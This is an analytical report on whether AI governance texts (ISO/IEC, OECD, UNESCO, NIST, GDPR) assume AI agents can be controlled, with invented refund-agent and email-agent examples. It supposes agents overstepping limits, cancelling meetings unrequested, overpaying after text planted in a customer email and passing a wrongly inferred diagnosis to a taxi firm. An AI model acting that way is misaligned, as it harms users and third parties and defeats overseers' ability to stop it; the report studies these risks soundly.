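# Controllability and autonomy as design assumptions in AI governance

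## The meaning of control, autonomy and acting without a prompt

A system is controllable if a person or other outside party can observe it, intervene in it, and take over or stop it. Its autonomy is the degree to which it acts without that kind of intervention. Most of the laws, technical standards and statements of principle that now apply to artificial intelligence were developed for systems that a person switches on, watches, switches off and is responsible for. They share the control assumption, which is that identifiable people can foresee what a system will do, see it happen and stop it.

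The control assumption fits a credit-scoring model or a chatbot fairly well, but it fits an AI agent less well. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools such as email, program code or payments. Some agents start work on a timer with nobody present. How well the assumption holds for agents depends on the rule and the system. Engineers, standards bodies and lawyers use "control" and "autonomy" differently, so these terms need to be defined first.

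### From a prompt to a loop

In a chatbot exchange, a person types a request and a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) returns an answer. The model then does nothing until the person types again. If the answer contains a draft letter, the person reads it and decides whether to send it.

An agent handles a request through a repeated cycle of steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that receives a task, "prompted or otherwise", and in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number only while the system is running. The model names a step, such as a database query or an email. The surrounding software carries it out with the relevant tool and adds the result to a record of everything done so far, from which the model produces the next step. A customer service agent might retrieve a ticket, look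 up the customer's account, draft a reply, check the draft against a policy and send it, without anyone having written down that sequence beforehand. Whether a step is harmful also depends on the steps before it. Emailing a summary to an outside address is harmless if the agent has just read a price list, but a breach if it has just read a medical file.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) still has a human supply the initial task, clarify it when necessary and authorise any action that needs approval. But a designer has to decide which actions need approval. In a chatbot exchange, every prompt was a checkpoint, because a person had to write it, read the answer and decide what to do with it. A chatbot without tools could affect the outside world only through that person.

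*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervisors cannot restore the checkpoint lost when an agent acts without a prompt, however diligent they are. Its main example is a "Secretary Agent" that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, processing dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each action, she is doing her old job again in a more tedious form. If she only checks the general pattern from time to time, she will find harm after it has built up. The paper divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. It locates the difficulty in the action phase, where monitoring would normally take place and where human attention drifts in any case. It therefore proposes moving most of the supervisor's work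 to the other two phases. She would set rules, limits and conditions for calling a human before the run, and review the logs after it.

This argument is philosophical, not experimental. It does not assume that the older arrangement worked well, since Baum and colleagues accept that human review of single outputs already works poorly in practice. A prompt gave a person an opportunity to decide, which they might not use.

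### Automation, autonomy and heteronomy

The standard vocabulary comes from *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022). A system is automated if, "under specified conditions", it "functions without human intervention". It is heteronomous if it operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". Autonomy requires considerably more, since an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal, or the field it was meant to work in, with nobody outside it intervening, controlling or overseeing the change.

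By that test, an agent that answers mail all night without help is automated, and it is heteronomous as long as its owner can step in. It would be autonomous only if it could change its goal or move into a different line of work without anyone being able to prevent it. The entry for "AI agent" in the same vocabulary accordingly describes an automated entity and does not use the word "autonomous".

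ISO/IEC also define an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This wording builds in the control assumption, since it makes people the source of the system's aims before any rule has assigned anyone a duty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used the same words in its own definition until 2023, when it removed "human-defined". The OECD's *What is AI?* suggests why. Some objectives are implicit in training data, and the engineer may not know what they are, while others emerge through interaction with users. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who began its development, but this is a much weaker claim, because that person may not have defined the objectives the system now pursues.

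The OECD also defines autonomy more loosely, as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once humans have delegated the work. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, points out that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under that definition, somebody else assigns the goal and the system only works out how to reach it.

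ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to SAE J3016, the standard behind the six levels of driving automation, lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term. One reason is that people had come to apply the word to anything automated. Another is that autonomy in law means self-government, while even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. The taxonomy also deprecates "control", because an engineer's control loop has little to do with what a court means by "actual physical control" of a car, and because saying that a driver lacks control may wrongly suggest that all human authority has gone.

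The driving standard also assigns roles by the system's design, not by how people behave. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This convention is sensible for classifying cars, but in governance it allows a supervisor who does no oversight in practice to satisfy a rule on paper.

In what follows autonomy is a matter of degree, close to the OECD's usage, and the stricter sense appears only under ISO's name.

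### Ends, means and the moment of starting

Much of the disagreement over definitions is about whether a system chooses its ends or only its means. Miehling and colleagues use "solution autonomy" for the freedom to choose how to reach a goal someone else has set, and "goal autonomy" for the power to generate the goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to law. In its account, only the human user has goal autonomy. The agent has solution autonomy, which lets it change its methods as new information arrives, recruit other AI systems as assistants and act directly on outside systems, for instance by making payments.

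The line between a user's goals and an agent's own is clear when the user's goal is narrow. An instruction to book the 9.40 train to Leeds settles nearly everything, but an instruction to keep the user's correspondence in order leaves the agent to work out what that means. If the agent puts off a journalist or moves a student's appointment, the person affected will see an aim that looks very much like the agent's own. The OECD accepts that AI systems can develop implicit sub-objectives and can set objectives for other systems. So the statement that humans alone hold goal autonomy is accurate about who issues the instruction, but it gives a regulator little information about how much of the outcome the instruction fixed.

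An unprompted start is different from an unrequested action. A run has an unprompted start if a timer or an event triggers it rather than a person's request. An action is unrequested if it falls outside what a person asked for, even if a person started the run. The complaint that an AI "acted on its own" can refer to either, and one can easily occur without the other. A backup program that copies a disk at two in the morning starts unprompted but does exactly what its administrator wanted. If a person asks an agent to find a free hour next week and it cancels a meeting to create one, the start was prompted but the cancellation was unrequested.

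Machines that act without a prompt have existed for a long time. A thermostat turns on the boiler whenever the room falls below a set temperature, and bidt mentions fire alarms and airbags as machines that have long acted without human control. Miehling and colleagues put the thermostat outside what they call functional agency, which requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first requirement, and in the simplest possible way. A nightly backup has more steps but is no different in kind. A timer starts a script, and the administrator could have read every line of it the day before.

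An email agent can run on a timer as simple as the backup's, which is roughly how the open-source agent OpenClaw works. When the timer fires, the software gives a language model the state of the inbox, some stored notes and a standing instruction. The model's output may be a reply, a deletion, a payment or nothing at all, and the owner has no script to read in advance.

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) provides the best evidence that designers divide the work this way. It examines the code, prompts and default settings of twelve open-source projects: four AI companions, four assistants, one system designed as both and three reusable components. Across these projects, code gives the model occasions to act, for example by waking it while the user is away, and the model determines what to do. It may revise its notes about the user, write an entry about its own day, or send a message.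 The researchers did not run the systems, so the study documents what designers left models free to do, not how often models use that freedom. The researchers also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. These people knew that they had set the timer themselves, but they still experienced what came next as the agent's choice.

A user's control over a model depends on whether code or a prompt enforces the user's limits. If the user wants to be left alone, code can block the model's messages, but a prompt only gives the model more text to process, so the model may still send them. The user cannot tell from the conversation which one is in use.

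*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes a similar view of agents in general, arguing that persistence, autonomy, goal-direction and work in open environments each have precedents, but that their combination in one general-purpose system is new. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is more cautious about how much has changed. He observes that most current agents still wait for an outside trigger, which may be a request, an event or a schedule. Deciding whether to act at all is a further problem, which he calls the activation problem. For example, an assistant might notice a critical warning at work, several family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It must judge which of these deserves an interruption, and the signals themselves do not determine their order of priority. His paper is purely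 theoretical. Although it counts a schedule as an outside trigger, the timers that Feng and colleagues examined often prompt the model only to look around, after which it may act or refrain. Part of the activation problem is therefore already left to ordinary language models, whether or not they handle it well.

### Responsibility, knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues explain why this should concern lawyers, drawing on four regulatory systems: UK rules for content platforms, data protection, UK financial services and the EU's AI Act. They start from the premise that those "who have control can be held responsible for what they control". Regulators assume that a firm can predict the risks of its activity and can therefore take measures against them. If the measures fail, they assume the firm can explain why and answer for the failure. Because a firm acts through its staff, its staff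 must have this foresight and control.

An agent weakens this chain in several places. Solution autonomy makes its actions hard to predict, and a model's explanation of its own reasoning may not be true. Knowledge is also divided among several parties. A model's developer knows its flaws but not how it will be used, the firms that adapt it know their sector but not every hidden flaw, and the final user knows the task but may know nothing of the flaws. Reed and colleagues take from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor the requirement that an accountable party have knowledge and control at the same time, and quite possibly no party in an AI supply chain has both.

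Reed and colleagues give two answers to the objection that employers are already responsible for unpredictable employees, and owners for faulty machines. First, AI agents do not reach decisions the way people do, so an employer's sense of what staff might do is a poor guide to what an agent might do. Second, legal responsibility for human agents and machines is not absolute either. It depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions were taken, so the original difficulty remains.

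A more serious objection comes from their own survey. Data protection law and UK financial regulation require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in principle a firm that fails is liable whatever the cause, so "the AI did it" is no defence. They concede this but add that, in practice, guidance and enforcement policy soften such duties to something like due diligence. They also conclude that the basic instruments of regulation are "still appropriate" for autonomous AI. The thesis is therefore narrower than it first appears. Losing control of an agent does not release anyone from liability, but it makes blame harder to justify and undermines duties to foresee, monitor and correct, because people may perform them faithfully and to little effect.

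"Knowledge" and "control" are still rather coarse terms for examining a particular rule or incident. "Knowledge" can mean predicting what a system will do or watching it act, and "control" can mean the power to start something or the power to stop it. This report therefore divides the control assumption into five conditions, set out below for two of the machines already described. Reed and colleagues offer no such list.

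| Condition of control | Nightly backup | Email agent on a timer |
|---|---|---|
| A person starts the action | No, a schedule does | No, a schedule does |
| A person can foresee it | Yes, from the script | Only in outline |
| A person can see it | Yes, in a short log | In principle, but at dozens of items an hour |
| A person can stop or undo it in time | Usually, by deleting the copy | A draft, yes; a sent message, no |
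| An identifiable person answers for it | The administrator | Probably the owner, though developers and suppliers shaped the risk |

Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor a system and can override or stop it. Reversibility concerns whether an action can be undone, how quickly, and with how much effort or expense. Accountability concerns who answers for the action. An unprompted start does little damage by itself. The backup starts without a person prompting it, and nobody minds because its administrator can foresee the result, check it and discard it. The email agent also starts unprompted, but its owner may have to answer for a message whose contents she could not predict and which she first reads after it has been sent.

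## How AI principles and the ISO standard describe a controllable system

A rule on AI may require systems to be controllable or assume that they already are, and the difference matters in cases like the email agent. If the rule requires control, an agent that nobody can stop breaches it, and the supplier or owner has to repair or withdraw the agent. If the rule assumes control, the same agent breaches nothing, but the assumption is false. Any duty based on that assumption, such as a duty to supervise, then achieves very little. The best-known statements of AI principles contain both requirements and assumptions, sometimes in neighbouring sentences.

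### Four statements of principle

The OECD, UNESCO, a Chinese expert committee and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have each published general, non-binding principles or guidance for AI.

The plainest requirement is in principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that systems that risk undue harm or behave undesirably can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The OECD added this clause in its 2024 revision, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. The OECD's summary of that revision says the overriding should happen "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it. Principle 1.2 separately lists human oversight as one example of a safeguard.

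The OECD says little about what such a mechanism should do. Its explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, recommends traceability, which helps investigators after the event, and risk management, which might lead a firm to install a stop mechanism. The page offers no guidance on how quickly a stop mechanism should work or who should be able to reach it.

Elsewhere the OECD takes control for granted. It says in its description of a system's life cycle that the decision to retire a system may come at any point during operation, which presupposes that somebody can carry it out. The accountability principle allows for differences in control, since people and organisations are to manage risks according to their roles, the context and "their ability to act". This is fair to a supplier who sold one component years ago, but it also means that a party with less control has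 less of a duty to manage risk, and that little is required of anyone if no party has much ability to act. The OECD's broader duty to answer for a system's proper functioning does not mention ability to act.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it is efficient, but holds that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". This assumes that people lose control by deciding to give it up, knowingly and within limits. The assumption fits a manager who lets an agent decline low-priority meetings, but not an agent that cancels a meeting because its user asked for a free hour, since the user never decided to hand over that power.

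UNESCO's position on responsibility is sturdier because it still applies after control is lost. It says an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability", which works as a rule about who answers for harm. It asks states to ensure that responsibility can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. UNESCO also calls for "final human determination" where a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. Neither the OECD nor the Chinese committee ties the human decision to reversibility. UNESCO's test requires someone to recognise an irreversible decision before the system makes it, but an ordinary payment or deletion may look reversible until someone tries to reverse it.

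China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee published eight principles in June 2019. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, provides an English version in *Translation* (2019). The preamble lists controllable AI as a goal. Under Principle V, systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" auditability and supervisability. This wording treats controllability as a matter of degree and as something developers have not yet achieved, so it relies less on the control assumption than the other texts do. However, it sets no minimum, so a system that nobody could stop last year complies if somebody can occasionally stop it this year.

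NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations, which NIST is now revising. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes that include defined roles for overseeing AI, documented oversight processes, plans for decommissioning, and a demonstration that a system "can fail safely", particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST also wants safety metrics to cover response times when a system fails, which neither the OECD nor the Chinese committee mentions. Another outcome, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, is that organisations have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use".

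These requirements are fairly concrete. But the last one applies when a system departs from its intended use, and it assumes that somebody has defined that use narrowly enough for staff to recognise a departure. Such a definition is easy to write for a credit-scoring model and hard to write for an agent with an instruction as open as keeping someone's correspondence in order. NIST acknowledges that the people in charge of one part of an AI system's development or use often lack full visibility or control over the other parts.

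An article in the National Law Review is more critical of documents like NIST's: "Most frameworks assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene." According to the article, the NIST approach works only if overseers understand the system, testing reveals how it will behave in use, and a person is positioned to intervene while it still matters. The criticism is partly right, because an organisation can define, assess and document an oversight process without showing that the person named in it could have stopped anything. But NIST does ask organisations to build and assess oversight, rather than simply assuming it exists. The article's own remedy, a senior individual with authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when, depends on the same three conditions.

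### The ISO specification

The principles leave open what a system needs before anyone can control it. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification that tries to answer that in engineering terms. The free preview covers the definitions, the overview and the start of the clause on control. Only buyers can read the detailed clauses on transfer, cost and testing, but the definitions and introduction give the main ideas behind them.

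ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough to be controlled, and it must be able to accept the controller's instructions and change its state by carrying them out. An engineer can check whether a particular system meets these conditions instead of assuming that it is controllable, and the system may fail them. ISO/IEC call controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, so a company's system can meet both conditions without anyone overseeing it.

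ISO/IEC define the controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so it could be a program, such as one that blocks large payments. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. Using a program as the controller is sensible engineering, since software reacts faster than people, but it leaves open who is responsible for the program.

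A state is a stage of a system's operation, which the controller recognises by internal parameters or outward signs. ISO/IEC recommend that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough for tests and operations, can be observed in logs or similar tools, and can be reached by defined commands. A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, as are any the controller is uncertain about.

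The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes safety from success. It gives the example of a credit system that wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed, but it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while working exactly as specified.

ISO/IEC concede that "unidentified states can always exist" in systems built with deep learning, the technique behind language models, because nobody can fully determine a model's possible outputs in advance. Designers can list the states of the surrounding software, such as "waiting" or "payment sent", but not everything the model might produce within those states. An agent built on a language model can therefore meet the first condition for controllability only in part.

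A controller applies controls at control points, which are parts of a system's interface such as a switch or a software function. The set of points needed for a particular purpose is the span of control. A controller engages control by taking over a set of these points and disengages by releasing them. Transfer of control is the handover from one controller to another. It does not by itself change what the system is doing; for example, an aircraft does not turn just because a new pilot takes the stick.

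Each of these operations uses resources such as time, energy and materials, and affects the outside world. Uncertainty may arise on both sides of a handover. ISO/IEC also recognise an "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because communication has failed or resources have run out. They warn, mainly for fields such as manufacturing and materials processing, that some changes to a system's surroundings cannot be undone.

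### An agent that pays refunds

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the complaint with the shop's policy, sets the refund amount, instructs the payment provider and emails the customer. The provider holds each refund for ten minutes before releasing it. A supervisor can see the agent's log and pause the agent.

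Before the agent handles any money, the shop has to define the agent's states. If the agent moves from "refund proposed" to payment in a fifth of a second, nobody can inspect the proposal, and the design fails ISO/IEC's recommendation that states last long enough for tests and operations. The shop can fix this by making proposals above £100 wait for approval, but it cannot list in advance every reason the model might find for paying. For example, text in a customer's email could lead the model to treat the kettle as a £600 coffee machine, and the log would still show a normal sequence of states ending in an ordinary refund.

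The control points might be a pause button for the whole agent, a hold on individual refunds, a limit on amounts, and the credential that lets the agent use the payment provider. To stop an overpayment, the supervisor needs the hold or the credential. Disabling the email function would be an intervention, but with the wrong span of control, since the customer would still get the money, only without a message.

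Suppose now that the shop has set no limit on amounts and the agent approves £600 for the kettle. Stopping the payment depends on a simple inequality, which follows from counting time as a cost of control:

time to notice + time to take over + time for the command to work < time until the effect is final

The monitoring software flags the refund after two minutes. The supervisor, who is dealing with another case, opens the alert five minutes later and spends four minutes reading the log. She presses pause at the eleventh minute. The agent stops at once, but the provider released the money a minute earlier.

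This agent was controllable under ISO/IEC's two conditions because it displayed its state and obeyed the command, but neither condition sets a time limit. ISO/IEC address the failure through a separate test of whether control is effective, with criteria that include whether it works as intended and has acceptable side effects. The shop could satisfy the inequality by holding refunds for an hour, a delay every honest customer would notice, or by having a program check each refund first and reject any larger than the original price. The program would act in well under a second and would not need any information about how the model works.

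When the supervisor takes over a case, she may not know whether the agent has already instructed the provider, and the agent may not register the pause until it has finished its current step. Both could then issue the same refund. ISO/IEC defines an "atomic operation" as one that a system guarantees either to perform or not to perform. If the payment is atomic and carries a unique reference, the supervisor will find it either made or not made, and the provider can refuse a duplicate. When she returns the case, the agent may reread the customer's original complaint and pay a second time unless its record shows that she has settled it.

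| Stage | State the controller must know | Controller who can act | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the complaint and order | Which customer and which purchase | Supervisor or program can pause the case | Ample, since nothing outside has changed |
| Agent sets an amount | The amount and the original price | Program can reject it; supervisor can approve it if the case waits | A fraction of a second without a hold |
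| Provider holds the payment | Whether the instruction has gone out | Supervisor, through the provider | Ten minutes |
| Provider releases the money | That the payment is final | Supervisor can only ask for the money back | None in which to prevent it |
| Supervisor returns the case | That both sides have recorded the outcome | Supervisor, who can delay the return | As long as she keeps the case |

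The pause button may also fail altogether. If the supervisor's screen loses its connection to the agent while the agent is still connected to the provider, the agent is in what ISO/IEC calls an out of control state and keeps paying. The shop can guard against this by making payments depend on a regular signal from the control system, so that they stop if the connection breaks. This is one practical way to meet NIST's demand that systems fail safely.

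Testing should cover all of this before the agent deals with real customers. The contents list of ISO/IEC's specification separates functional from non-functional tests and includes validation after the event. In a functional test of the refund agent, staff would press pause at each stage of a trial refund and check what happens. In a non-functional test, they would time the pause while five hundred complaints are waiting, or deliberately cut the connection. Later, they could compare the logged times of real interventions with the times they had assumed. If supervisors usually need eleven minutes, the ten-minute hold is too short.

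### Whether control can be guaranteed

Requiring a company to keep its AI system controllable, however clear the requirement, assumes that the company can do so. If nobody can build a controllable version of some kind of agent, enforcing the requirement effectively bans that kind of agent. Without enforcement, the agent stays in use in violation of the requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, raises the same problem.

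Changes in ISO/IEC's wording show how easily a recommendation can come to read as a description. An early statement of purpose for its specification held that the key points for observing and changing a system's state "should be identified", and that a transfer of control "should be easily executable". In the published introduction, the points "are identified", and the transfer "ideally" happens within reasonable limits. The change may reflect only ISO's drafting conventions, which keep requirements out of introductions, but the new wording reads as if the points had already been identified.

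In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that some agents should not be built. They rank agents by how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then calls tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that safety risks are the most worrying because they can kill people. They find no clear benefit at the highest level that would justify the harm. In one of their examples, US warning computers falsely indicated a huge Soviet missile attack in 1980, and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

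This position takes the premise seriously, since it permits building a system only if control will last. The best reply is that the scale measures the wrong thing, because access and reversibility predict damage better than whether a system writes code. A coding agent that writes and runs programs on an isolated computer, with no network connection and a fresh backup, stands near the top of the scale, yet its owner can discard everything it does. The refund agent writes no code and stands lower, but it can send money that the shop will never recover. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that they object only to code that runs outside constraints people have set, which would exempt the isolated agent. But safety would then depend mostly on the constraints rather than the ban, and the dispute would be about whether the constraints hold.

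Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that people can usually keep AI systems under control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread over decades while institutions adapted. They argue that control requires neither perfecting a model's values nor having a person check every output. Engineers already have other methods, many from computer security and the safety of complex machines. They can give a system only the access its task needs, make it fall back to a safe state when something breaks, install circuit breakers that halt it at set thresholds, and audit what it has done. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies have a commercial reason to use such methods, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth running. They expect a growing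 share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

The refund agent case supports much of this view. A price check, a payment hold and a restricted credential would have prevented the £600 refund whatever the model produced, and none of them requires a scientific advance. On this view, engineers can make the assumption of controllability true for individual deployments.

But showing that engineers can make the assumption true does not show that they have. The commercial argument is strong where the firm that runs the agent notices its mistakes and pays for them, as the shop would when its accounts failed to balance. It is weaker where the losses fall on outsiders or where a serious error is rare enough for the firm to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can lead firms to cut corners, but consider this an old problem for regulators in each industry. Restricting access also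 makes general-purpose agents less useful, because people buy them for how much they can reach. A person who runs an email agent at home has no safety engineer and no payment provider to hold its messages. If the agent ignores a journalist's urgent question, the owner may never hear about the harm to the journalist.

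## Data protection law and agents that choose what data to use

An email agent reads messages that contain personal data, which most countries protect with binding rules. Data protection law makes one party, the data controller, answerable for each use of personal data. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. This rests on the assumption that somebody has made those decisions, usually before collecting anything. But an agent that chooses its own steps also chooses which messages to read, what to infer from them and which companies to share the information with.

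### The accountable controller since 1980

The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 defined a data controller as the party with authority under national law to decide the contents and use of personal data. It remained the controller even if "an agent on its behalf" handled the data, which in 1980 meant something like an outside computer bureau. The controller had to specify its purposes by the time it collected the data and was accountable for following the other principles. These rules suited an organisation that kept files on its customers and knew what its programs did with them.

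The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 replaced legal competence with a factual test, under which the controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses the same test, as does the version the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to show that it complies, and a controller that cannot explain what its system did will have difficulty doing so.

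The factual test is hard to apply to agents. European regulators' guidance lets a controller leave minor technical choices to a contractor, but not the "essential means", such as which data to use, how long to keep them and who receives them. A contractor that decides these things itself becomes a controller. An agent may also decide them, but it cannot become a controller, because the GDPR limits that role to people and organisations. So either the party that deployed the agent determined the means by deploying it, or no one determined them.

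Regulators take the first view. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, treats an agent as a means of processing that the controller selects, and the agent's degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a similar position in a January 2026 report on agentic AI, which is not formal guidance. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* concedes that developers and deployers lack full control over how agents behave, but they still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. Reed and colleagues give a legal argument for this view. A controller that adopts an agent able to determine purposes and means has, by that choice, made a decision about them, so it cannot separate the agent's acts from its own.

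This reasoning keeps the controller answerable, but it treats the controller's decision as made when it deployed the agent. The controller then answers for choices it may not have foreseen, about data it may not have known the agent would find.

### A clinic letter and a private user

Suppose a woman subscribes to a personal assistant agent that a software company runs on its own servers. She connects her email and tells the agent to keep her calendar in order. One morning a timer starts the agent, which finds a hospital letter giving her three appointments at a kidney unit. It adds the dates to her calendar, infers that she has kidney disease and will be too tired to drive, and stores both conclusions in its memory. It then books a taxi for each visit through a booking platform, which receives her name, address and appointment times. It also sends the taxi company a note that the passenger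 is a kidney patient who may need help to the door. In fact she is healthy, and the hospital is testing whether she can donate a kidney to her brother.

No one prompted the run or requested the bookings. The taxi company is a controller of the data it receives, because it decides how to use its passenger records. The booking platform probably is too, unless it only relays bookings on someone else's instructions.

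The software company's position is harder to settle. The AEPD classes a firm that supplies a whole agent as a processor, a contractor that handles data on a controller's instructions. But the AEPD has in mind customers that are organisations with their own duties. Here the customer is a private person, and the GDPR does not apply to "a purely personal or household activity", such as writing letters or keeping an address book. If the software company is only a processor, it takes its instructions from someone who has no duties under the GDPR.

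Under the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to firms that provide the means for household processing, which closes part of this gap. The software company also decides which services the agent can reach, how long its memory lasts and whether it asks before booking, and it is probably a controller for those decisions. This fits the approach of the ICO, which expects most people to get assistants from outside providers and doubts that they could govern such systems unaided. It therefore looks to suppliers to put governance in place before they sell.

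If the woman runs open-source software on her own computer, there may be no supplier that handles her data, unless the agent sends text to a language model elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the EU has read the household exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details of her parish colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech householder whose security camera also filmed the street. Booking a taxi looks more private than either. If the exemption applies, it would cover everything the agent does until the two companies receive the data, including anything it does with her brother's messages about his illness, which are in the same mailbox. He would then have no claim against her under the GDPR for what her agent did with them. She would lose the exemption if she used the agent for a business. The AEPD expressly excludes domestic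 use from its guidance, although it notes that such use may also raise compliance questions.

### What the duties presume

The rest of the example assumes that the software company runs the agent and is a controller. The company then has the following duties, each of which presumes that it knows something in advance.

| Duty in the GDPR | What the controller must do | What somebody has to know beforehand |
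|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Article 5) | Collect data for specific, stated purposes and avoid incompatible uses | What the data are for |
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Use only the data the purpose requires | Which data the task will need |
| Transparency (Articles 12 to 14) | Tell people who is using their data, why, and who will receive them | The uses and the recipients |
| Consent, where the controller relies on it (Articles 7 and 9) | Obtain a free, specific and informed agreement, which must be explicit for health data | What the person is agreeing to |
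| Erasure (Articles 17 and 19) | Delete data on a valid request and notify the recipients | Where the data and their copies are |
| Protection by design (Article 25) | Build in safeguards when choosing the means and during processing | What could go wrong |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Avoid fully automated decisions with serious effects, outside certain exceptions | Which outputs amount to decisions about a person |

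The software company can state a purpose before launch, but "adding appointments to your calendar" would cover the three dates and not the cars, while "helping you manage your life" would be too vague to show her how her data would be used. The ICO warns that organisations may set overly broad purposes so that they cover everything an agent might do. The company could instead define several narrow purposes, such as recording dates and arranging travel, and make the agent ask her before moving from one to another. It has to build in that request before launch, because it cannot supply a purpose after the platform has received the data.

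In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister €3.7 million over a tax administration database of suspected fraud. According to the authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the tax administration had not properly specified the database's purposes in advance and had kept inaccurate records for too long. By then, about 200,000 people had received a letter about their entry, but only about half had learned the reason for it. This was a conventional database, not an agent, so the difficulty of stating a purpose in advance did not begin with agents.

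Minimisation is easier to meet, provided the company limits what the agent can access and send. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, a simple program could extract the date, time and place from the hospital letter and pass only those to the language model. The taxi company needs a pick-up time and two addresses, not the diagnosis. But an agent that never sees the words "renal unit" cannot work out that a patient might need a lift. Some of the organisations that the ICO consulted objected that restricted access would significantly limit what agents can do. The ICO responds that an organisation needs a justifiable reason for access, and that possible future usefulness is not enough.

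An agent can also reduce how much data circulates. The AEPD points out that a person who books travel on a website may pick up tracking cookies, which an agent using a direct connection could avoid.

The inference about kidney disease also turns a scheduling task into the processing of health data. The GDPR puts health data in a special category with stricter conditions, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the category includes sensitive facts that someone can deduce from other data. The ICO says organisations should assess beforehand whether an agent might make such inferences. If it might, they need either a legal ground for the inferences or technical measures to restrict them. The software company could meet this duty before launch, because it can foresee that a mailbox will contain medical letters, but it could not foresee this particular inference or that it would be wrong. Once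 the mistake is in the agent's memory, it may affect later decisions, such as whether to accept a dinner invitation. She can have the mistake corrected only after she notices it.

### Telling people and asking them

Before launch, the software company can tell its customer that the agent reads her mail and may share details with transport companies. It cannot name the two transport companies, because the agent has not chosen them yet. The AEPD says controllers must tell people the identity of any additional recipients an agent brings in. In this case, the software company can do so only when the agent makes the booking, or afterwards from a log.

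The platform and the taxi company have their own transparency duties, since they received her data from someone else. The GDPR normally gives them at most a month to explain what they hold. They may not realise they need to, because the booking looks to them like one she made herself. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people do not know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights. Her brother is worse off, since he may never be told that an agent has read his messages.

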